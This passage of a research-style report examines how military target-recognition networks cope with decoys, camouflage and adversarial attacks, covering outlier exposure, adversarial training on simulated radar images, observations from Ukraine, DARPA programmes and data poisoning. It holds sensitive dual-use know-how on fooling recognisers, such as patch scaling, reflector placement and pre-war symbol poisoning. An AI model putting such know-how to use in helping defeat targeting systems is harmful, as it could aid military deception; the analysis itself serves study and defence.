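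| Random noise | 27.0 | 99.5 | 21.3 | 99.5 |

The ordinary classifier was more confident about random noise than about real vehicles, and outlier exposure fixed this almost completely. With all ten classes and 25 images of each, it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 90.6% to 89.3%. But it raised the score on the held-out vehicles, the nearest thing here to a decoy, by only two to six points. Increasing the number of real target images from 5 to 25 per class helped far more, raising that score by 17 points even with outlier exposure.

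An AUROC of 84 is not good enough for the area with 80 decoys. If both sets of confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 18 of the 20 vehicles would let through about 36 decoys, and one that keeps 14 would let through about 15. The invented recogniser above did considerably better, letting through 20 and 4 decoys. A classifier with hundreds of images per class would probably also do better, but it is unclear by how much.

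The held-out vehicles may also be too easy to reject. Networks trained on MSTAR may rely partly on the ground, so a classifier might reject an unknown vehicle because of the unfamiliar soil beneath it, whereas a decoy stands in the same fields as the real vehicles. Zhang and Ranganath report in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that methods that rely on a network's outputs or features struggle with unknown objects that share a background with known ones. Regmi (2026) writes in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* that objects that closely resemble a known class are inherently hard to detect, and that research has concentrated on easier cases.

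None of the held-out vehicles in these experiments appeared among the training outliers, so the results all concern new types of object. Rejecting a decoy of a familiar design should be easier, possibly much easier. Van Etten's patch detector, for instance, almost entirely missed two patterns that were absent from its training. Developers should therefore report rejection rates for familiar and new designs separately. To measure the rate for new designs, they should keep at least one whole decoy design out of training, since new photographs of a known design only test rejection of familiar ones.

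### Attacking the outliers during training

Adversarial training and outlier exposure can be combined. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, call the result adversarial outlier exposure. In outline, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(f_\theta(\tilde x+\delta),U)\Big].$$

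The first attack is designed to make the network misidentify a target, and the second to make it confident about a non-target. For example, the second attack might alter a picture of a civilian truck so that the network classifies it as a tank. Training then lowers the network's confidence on the altered picture as well. In effect, this creates outliers that are closer to the targets than any in the original collection.

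On SAMPLE, a dataset of paired real and simulated radar images, this nearly doubled the detection of unknown objects in what Inkawhich and colleagues call key settings, and improved classification. It did especially well when the training images of targets were all simulated. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can help with confusers, though the average gain across all settings is probably smaller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* also reports that attacking artificial outliers during training improved both outlier detection and adversarial robustness.

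The combination matters most if the enemy attacks the reject option. *RODEO* (2025) compares ordinary and adversarially trained outlier detectors on general images, with and without a 1,000-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the ordinary detector's AUROC from 93.1 to 0.0, completely reversing its ranking, while the adversarially trained detector fell from 87.4 to 70.2. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary detector fell from 86.6 to 0.0 and the adversarially trained one from 79.6 to 61.3. On handwritten digits, adversarial training did not reduce performance on clean images, and the detector scored 99.4 without an attack and 94.6 under it.

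Those attacks changed pixels, but somebody could also paint an adversarial pattern on an inflatable tank, or bolt reflectors inside it, to make it more convincing to a particular network. Hiding a real tank is at least as worrying, and a reject option gives the enemy another way to do it. Instead of making the network mistake the tank for a truck, the enemy can make the tank look odd enough to be rejected, for instance with false seams or a patch of insulation that hides the engine's heat. The first half of the combined objective offers some protection by training the network to stay correct on altered targets, but only for the changes that the developers thought to include.

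### Training on simulated vehicles

Few armies have hundreds of radar images of an enemy's tanks, let alone of its decoys. Simulation could supply both. A program takes a three-dimensional model of the object, computes its radar echo from every direction and turns the echoes into images. But a network trained on these images loses accuracy on real ones, a loss called the synthetic-to-measured gap.

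The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to study the differences between simulated and measured images. It has about 1,300 pairs of these images, covering ten vehicle types. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the ground in the simulated images is a uniform rough surface, so its brightness and graininess differ noticeably from those of the measured ground.

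In other respects SAMPLE makes recognition too easy. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that its creators modelled the same vehicles that the radar had measured, down to details in the photographs. They also shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated partner, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. The images cover only 70 degrees of viewing direction. Camus and colleagues undid the alignment and added other versions of two vehicles. The best training method had scored 91% on the original test, but no method exceeded 49% on the new one. Shifting the training images at random raised the best score on the new test to 66%.

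They then built a harder test with MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry. They simulated training images from ordinary vehicle models found on the internet, some with wrong dimensions, missing parts or turrets pointing the wrong way, and tested the trained networks on measured MSTAR images. The table shows, for the same network throughout, what adversarial training contributed when used as a regulariser to improve accuracy on unaltered images, not to resist attacks.

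| Training images and test | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE, original test | 63.8% | 76.8% |
| SAMPLE with random shifts, harder test | 38.5% | 47.8% |
| MOCEM | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| MOCEM with random shifts | 43.1% | 54.5% |
| MOCEM with random shifts, ground, noise and resolution | 50.5% | 66.7% |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap in every row, by between 4 and 16 points, but it was far from sufficient. The result in the last row is due as much to random variation of the simulated scene as to adversarial training. This variation also removes the need to guess how bright the real ground will be. Using a larger network and averaging over several networks and shifted copies of each image brought the final score to 75%. Combining methods could also reduce accuracy. On MOCEM images with random shifts, adding noise and dropout to adversarial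 training lowered it from 54.5% to 36.9%. Every run converged normally, so such failures were not visible in the training record.

For the last row, Camus and colleagues used a single-step attack, which was faster than PGD and gave better results. Single-step attacks risk catastrophic overfitting, which would make them a doubtful choice for training a network that has to resist attacks. That risk is less of a concern here because the scores come from unaltered images. For the same reason, the scores are not evidence that the trained network would resist an enemy's reflectors.

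Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score 95% or more, well above 75%, but the standard test reuses the vehicles from training. When Camus and colleagues trained on one measured T-72 and tested on another, accuracy for that class fell from 93% to 72%. For the BMP-2, it fell from 80% to 68%. Their simulated training set gave 77% on the T-72 and 80% on the BMP-2. Two classes are a small sample, but simulated data may already be competitive with measured data when the enemy's vehicles differ from those in the library.

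Better simulators have since closed more of the gap. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared MOCEM, which searches a model for the shapes that dominate an echo, with Salsa, which follows rays as they bounce around the scene. Networks trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6% on measured MSTAR images, those trained on Salsa images scored 86.4%, and those trained on both scored 87.9%. They report a similar result in a single-blind test with a different radar and different targets, in which the team that trained the network had never seen the test images.

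Salsa is also fast. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), one graphics processor produced 21,600 training images in about seven minutes. This speed allowed the team to test how the simulated ground affects accuracy, which it can do because part of the pulse bounces between the ground and the vehicle. Accuracy was 77.9% without those bounces, 79.4% with flat ground and between 82.3% and 86.4% with nine kinds of rough ground. Choosing among the nine at random during training gave 86.5%, so developers do not need to know in advance what ground a target will be on. The method still includes single-step adversarial training, but the team did not test it without that training. The 16 points from 2022 therefore remain the best estimate of adversarial training's contribution, which could be smaller with better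 images.

None of these three studies trained on decoys, although their simulators could produce them. At Salsa's rate, simulating fifty decoy designs would take about 35 minutes. Most of the effort would go into building accurate models of the decoys, with the right metal coating, seams and supports, and someone would have to examine a real decoy first.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the network trained on both simulators in the 2025 study mistook 20.4% of the T-72 images for a T-62. The two tanks are similar in size but different in shape, and a careful replica would look more like a T-72 than a T-62 does. Second, adversarial training may make decoys more convincing, as the toy model of strong and weak features suggested. It probably helps with simulated images because the network learns to ignore small differences, such as the simulator's errors, and the flaws in a good decoy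 may be just as small. An easy check would be to simulate a tank and a slightly flawed copy, train one network with adversarial examples and one without, and compare how often each accepts the copy.

### Real vehicles that look wrong

A recogniser that rejects unfamiliar objects will also reject real targets in unfamiliar conditions. In a 2023 study, Inkawhich trained a classifier on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees. In images taken at 30 degrees, real vehicles of known types scored about as low as the held-out confusers. A threshold strict enough to reject most confusers also rejected most of these vehicles, and loosening it enough to keep the vehicles let many confusers through. He concludes that this design cannot combine good accuracy at both angles with reliable rejection.

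Suppose 10 of the 20 vehicles in the invented example appear from an unfamiliar angle and score like decoys. The strict threshold would accept 7 of the 10 familiar views but only 5% of the unfamiliar ones, so the force would hit 7 or 8 vehicles instead of 14.

Adversarial training may reduce the conflict. Inkawhich (2021), in *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, reports that combining it with outlier exposure gave high accuracy in difficult conditions and reliably rejected unknown targets that closely resembled known ones. The later study used ordinary outlier exposure and at most 25 images per class, so the two findings do not contradict each other. It is unclear which of these two differences explains the better result.

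Cover creates the same conflict for cameras. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test with photographs of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage. The vehicles are close to the camera and usually easy to see, but the types are hard to tell apart because the cover hides distinguishing details and six of the seven have similar barrels, turrets, hulls and tracks. The same details would also separate a real vehicle from a replica. A model that has learned to treat a missing road wheel or a blurred turret edge as a sign of a decoy could reject a real tank that is under a net or has lost its side skirts to a mine.

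Developers can reduce the problem by training on incomplete vehicles. Camus and colleagues randomly delete some of the brightest points from their simulated radar images, and they plan to rotate turrets and add or remove fuel tanks. But if a network learns to tolerate a variation in real vehicles, it will also tolerate that variation in decoys.

Decoy makers will adapt, since they can see which of their decoys draw fire. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment* (Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes updating the recogniser with samples collected where it operates, and Inkawhich's dissertation reports that a small number of samples can improve it quickly. In a war, somebody would have to confirm which of the collected objects were decoys, because each real tank mislabelled as a decoy would train the network to reject similar tanks.

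Better decoys also cost more, which limits how many the enemy can field. Suppose an enemy with 20 real vehicles has to add a metal skin and a heater to each decoy to fool a recogniser, and this makes decoys four times as expensive. The budget that bought 80 decoys now buys 20. Even if the recogniser cannot tell any of the new decoys from a real vehicle, half of the shots will hit real targets, up from one in five.

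## Evidence from war and from defence test programmes

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys, and Russia has also changed how some of its aircraft, ships and trucks look. Russia probably intended some of these changes to fool recognition software, but the public evidence that they worked is mostly opinion and inference.

### What observers have seen in Ukraine

| Observation | Evidence that it happened | Evidence of an effect on software |
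|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers, 2023 | Satellite images | Remark by a named US official |
| Aircraft silhouettes on airfields | Satellite images | Press inference |
| Dark paint on Black Sea warships | Press report | Press inference |
| Striped Russian trucks, 2026 | Press reports | Opinion of a named outside expert |
| Foam and wooden decoy drones | Press reports | None |
| Fake radio call at Kotlyne, 2025 | Named witness | None (aimed at people) |
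| Loudspeakers at Lyptsi, 2024 | Analysts' report | None (aimed at people) |

The tyres are the best-known case. Satellite images from August 2023 show them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from Ukraine. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as official confirmation of its own theory about the tyres. Her quoted words don't fully support that, because she was talking about software that examines pictures of aircraft taken from above, and she named no missile, failure rate or source for Russia's intentions.

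Even if the tyres did defeat missiles, those missiles may not have used a neural network. The Storm Shadow missiles that Ukraine had received compare an infrared image with a stored library of targets, which older matching methods can do without a neural network. Adversarial training in its usual form would not apply to a seeker that used those methods.

The evidence for the other Russian paintwork is weaker. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, but these could fool a person looking at satellite images as easily as they could fool a program. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* also reports that Black Sea warships received new dark paint at about the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow. The timing is reasonable evidence of Russia's intent, but not evidence that the paint worked.

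The striped trucks are the closest wartime parallel to adversarial camouflage. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple reported for Radio Free Europe in June 2026 that Russia was painting military vehicles with vivid stripes to counter Ukraine's AI-guided Hornet drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told him that the paint makes vehicles unlike the images the classifier learned from, though any one pattern would work only briefly. His explanation is plausible even if nobody optimised the stripes, because random patterns also made simulated cars harder to detect. *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (Novak, 2026), a Croatian press report, says that many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions.

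The effect also depends on the software's task. Some drones have automatic terminal guidance, which steers them through the last part of the flight. If an operator selects the truck on a screen and the software only has to follow it, vivid stripes could make the truck easier to track. Stripes are mainly a problem for software that has to recognise the truck without an operator's help.

### Tricks aimed at people

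Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, gives a first-hand account of a deception that worked on people. In January 2025 he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and did not know who held a trench at nearby Kotlyne. He radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench, because he knew the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed three figures, one of them unarmed, leaving a bunker there and checking the trench, so he learned that the Russians held it.

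The thermal camera only recorded the result, and the trick involved no recognition software. Maurin wants armies to try to deceive the enemy's automated classifiers too, but he calls that effect "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded a company that develops decoys, which makes his admission that the evidence is missing somewhat more credible.

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, describe a similar trick at Lyptsi in December 2024. Before ground robots attacked, drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to deceive soldiers with recorded Ukrainian voices.

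According to Ryan and Singer, US military doctrine aims deception at the enemy decision maker and normally treats enemy surveillance systems as a way to deliver the false information. An army that follows this doctrine will judge a decoy by what the enemy commander did, and may never check whether it fooled a classifier.

Decoy drones can deceive a radar crew, conventional signal processing or a neural network, and their use alone does not show which of these they deceive. Maurin describes Russia's foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones, which carry a lens that gives them a radar echo close to that of an armed Shahed. According to press reports he cites, such decoys have made up half of the drones in some attacks.

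Ukraine's response to decoys shows that cheaper interceptors can be an alternative to better recognition. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western interceptor at several hundred thousand dollars or more, and says this gap is why Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors such as the $2,500 Sting. If letting an armed drone through would cost $1 million, a $500,000 interceptor is worth using only when the chance that the drone is armed exceeds one in two. For a Sting, a chance of one in 400 is enough, so the defender hardly needs to tell armed drones from decoys.

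### What defence programmes have published

DARPA's main public programme on defences was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its starting point, according to DARPA's *GARD* page, was that defences tend to work only against particular attacks, a problem that also appeared in the radar experiments. The programme set out to find defences against broad categories of attack and to test them in realistic scenarios. Its public products are mainly tools: a testbed called Armory, a software library for attacks and defences, a dataset of physical patches, and sample defences for researchers to practise on.

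In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that some of the tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek gave no scores, so his statement is not evidence that the tools protect a fielded recogniser. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the programme was ending.

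*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes GARD's seventh evaluation in some detail. The test used simulated street scenes in which the attacker could fill a green rectangle with any pattern. GARD pasted the pattern into the finished image, so the scene's weather and nearby objects did not affect it as they would a real patch. The paper rebuilt the scenes to draw the patches inside the simulator. Its detector had only two classes, vehicles and pedestrians, a much simpler task than distinguishing a T-72 from a replica.

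DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole systems instead of developing defences. It is building a red team to attack the systems as an enemy would. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, based on an interview with the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, gives a planned schedule of about two years: four months of planning, nine months of exercises on unmanned ground vehicles, a repeat with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the ground vehicles carry colour cameras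 and lidar, and the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once. It also receives different amounts of information about the system, which should show how much an attacker's knowledge matters.

These documents contain aims and designs but no results. Any future results may be only partly relevant to target recognition, because the ground vehicles use their software mainly to drive themselves over rough terrain, where an error might be mistaking a painted shape for a ditch rather than missing a tank.

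Allied and US laboratories have published more numbers, but mostly about attacks. TNO in the Netherlands attacked aircraft and vehicle detectors, and a project with South Korea's Agency for Defense Development produced one of the strongest adversarial patterns for vehicles. In tests of defences, adversarial training on simulated radar echoes at MIT Lincoln Laboratory hardly improved robustness, while the Air Force Research Laboratory reported clear gains in rejecting unknown vehicles. None of these published tests of defences took place in the field.

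### Whether optimised attacks are practical

The best-known sceptical study is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and concluded that attacks designed to hide the asset are usually impractical because they require too much knowledge and there are often cheaper ways to hide it. For example, an enemy who could edit the images inside the system could probably do something more destructive.

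One of their own experiments weakens the argument about knowledge. They trained a small network to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with pixel changes made on various practice networks.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The network itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

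Complete secrecy raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. Even when the attacker's own training pictures were heavily blurred, the target's accuracy was still only 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 may be so alike that the attacker's practice network was unusually similar to the target. The target had also not been adversarially trained. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept most of its accuracy under transfer attacks, so adversarial training may help most against these attacks, which need the least access of any pixel attack.

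The physical trial supports the sceptics better. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) printed patches about 1.2 metres square, put them on the roof of a Jeep and on the ground in the Californian desert, and filmed from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. In digital tests, the larger patch had reduced one detector's average precision from 71 to 2, while a random pattern of the same size had no effect. In the drone footage, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

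Zhang and colleagues' account of the trial is slightly more favourable to the attacker. Below about 30 metres, the patches sometimes made the detector draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. That would spoil the detector's measurement of the Jeep's position but would hardly hide the vehicle.

The likely cause of the failure was scale. One digital patch was a square 160 pixels wide in satellite imagery, or 48 metres at 30 centimetres per pixel. The printed version was about 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. The usual remedy is to resize the patch randomly during optimisation, but only one of the patches was made this way, and it did no better.

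This makes the trial a test of poorly scaled patches. Du and colleagues' roof patch, of similar size, weakened an ordinary detector from 40 to 60 metres up, though not reliably. The two trials differ in altitude, detector and location, but together they suggest that a patch can work if its user designs it for the right distance. That is difficult against a surveillance aircraft whose distance the user cannot control, but easier against an attack drone, which has to come close to its target.

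Zhang and colleagues also calculate that an attack that succeeds in 99% of video frames would still reveal a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, or once per 100 frames at 30 frames per second. They acknowledge that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. But successive frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle, so the attack's failures would probably come in clusters, and a drone might cross the whole area while the patch is working.

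For radar, they simulated corner reflectors 30 centimetres wide on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger scenes. A reflector on the centre of each vehicle cut a detector's average precision from 57 to 32, while reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After retraining with the reflectors, the score was 56. This is the clearest published success for robustness training in a defence study, but the test was easy because the reflector was in the same central position in training and testing, and nobody optimised new positions against the retrained detector. When Peng and colleagues did optimise positions, a trained classifier was only 46% accurate against three scatterers.

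They recommend combining sensors because a printed patch does not fool radar. This is good advice, but their own case study, the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, shows that several sensors can fail on the same object. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends strong cyber defence as the first protection against many adversarial attacks. This would stop an attacker from editing images, but would not prevent physical changes to a target, such as painting a truck.

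The main reply to the sceptics is that an enemy doesn't need an optimised attack on a secret network. Tyres and stripes require no access to the target's software, and neither does a patch developed on a public model. Wang, Lau and colleagues found that detectors fine-tuned from such a model inherit its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion also doesn't cover decoys, the most common form of deception in Ukraine, which they excluded partly because of limited time and the sponsor's preference.

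The two positions are compatible. Precisely optimised patterns are probably rare in war, and crude changes in appearance are common. If so, developers should worry less about gaining the last few points of robustness to PGD and more about recognising vehicles that look unlike anything in the training set.

### Why field reports cannot settle the question

An army that discovers a weakness in its recogniser has good reason to keep it secret, and so does an enemy that has found a pattern that fools it. The public therefore hears mostly about visible measures, such as tyres, and successes that someone wants to publicise.

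Successful deception also leaves few traces. If software misses a truck, it raises no alert, and probably nobody reviews the footage. If a missile hits a good decoy, the attacker may record it as a destroyed vehicle. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that attacks that hide objects are hard to discover because their purpose is to go unnoticed.

Even complete loss records could mislead, because the army does not choose at random which trucks to paint. Suppose stripes have no effect, and drones hit 5% of trucks that drive at night and 25% of those that drive by day. If 80 of 100 striped trucks drive at night, but only 20 of 100 plain trucks do, the drones hit 9 striped trucks and 21 plain ones. The stripes would appear to have more than halved the losses.

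A striped pattern that protected trucks in May may fail in June because the enemy retrained the recogniser, bought a better camera or told operators to override it. An outside observer sees only that more striped trucks are being destroyed and can't tell which of these changes was responsible.

Armies could get better evidence by running an ordinary and an adversarially trained recogniser on the same drone footage they already have, so that the vehicles and lighting are the same for both. Analysts would have to search part of the footage by eye to find vehicles that both recognisers had missed. This would measure how much adversarial training helps against the enemy's current patterns, but not against patterns designed to defeat the new recogniser.

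### Retraining on material from the war

Moore mentioned the tyres to argue for faster retraining. She wants users near the front to label new pictures and send them to update the model, because the enemy can change methods the day after a six-month update arrives. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that a software update can reach its users within hours. Discovering the attack could take any length of time.

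A recogniser's usefulness depends on how quickly it can be updated. Suppose the enemy introduces a new pattern every 30 days, each pattern defeats the old model, and discovery and retraining together take 14 days. The recogniser works for 16 days out of every 30. If an update takes six months, the model is always out of date. Adversarial training could preserve some accuracy during the first 14 days, but only if its robustness extends to patterns absent from the training data.

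The enemy can also influence what the recogniser learns. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis makes it possible to corrupt data as a military strategy. Their warning applies generally to AI systems that support military decisions, including the Maven Smart System, which the United States has used for targeting in its conflict with Iran. Target recognisers are especially exposed because the enemy owns the objects in the pictures they learn from.

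An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that an enemy who expects others to photograph his armoured vehicles could add a distinctive symbol to them, such as a red star. A network trained on those pictures might learn to associate tanks with red stars, and the enemy could paint over the stars when war begins. This is an example of data poisoning, which the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* describes as primarily done before a conflict.

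Standard adversarial training would probably not prevent this. A large, bright star is a strong feature that small pixel changes cannot remove, so by the reasoning of Tsipras and colleagues, the training could make the network rely on it more. Training with patches that sometimes cover the star, or with pictures of the same vehicles without it, should work better.

Wartime retraining has a similar weakness. If Ukraine adds hundreds of pictures of striped trucks to its training data, the network may learn that stripes indicate a truck. Russia could then paint stripes on wrecks and sheds to draw fire. Developers could reduce this risk by adding stripes to pictures of buildings, civilian vehicles and other non-targets, so that stripes do not predict the label.

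Mislabelled decoys are harder to correct. Analysts can wait for confirmation from a second sensor or an inspection of the wreck, and test each new model on older, trusted pictures before releasing it. If these checks add 10 days to the 14 in the example, the recogniser works for only 6 days out of 30.
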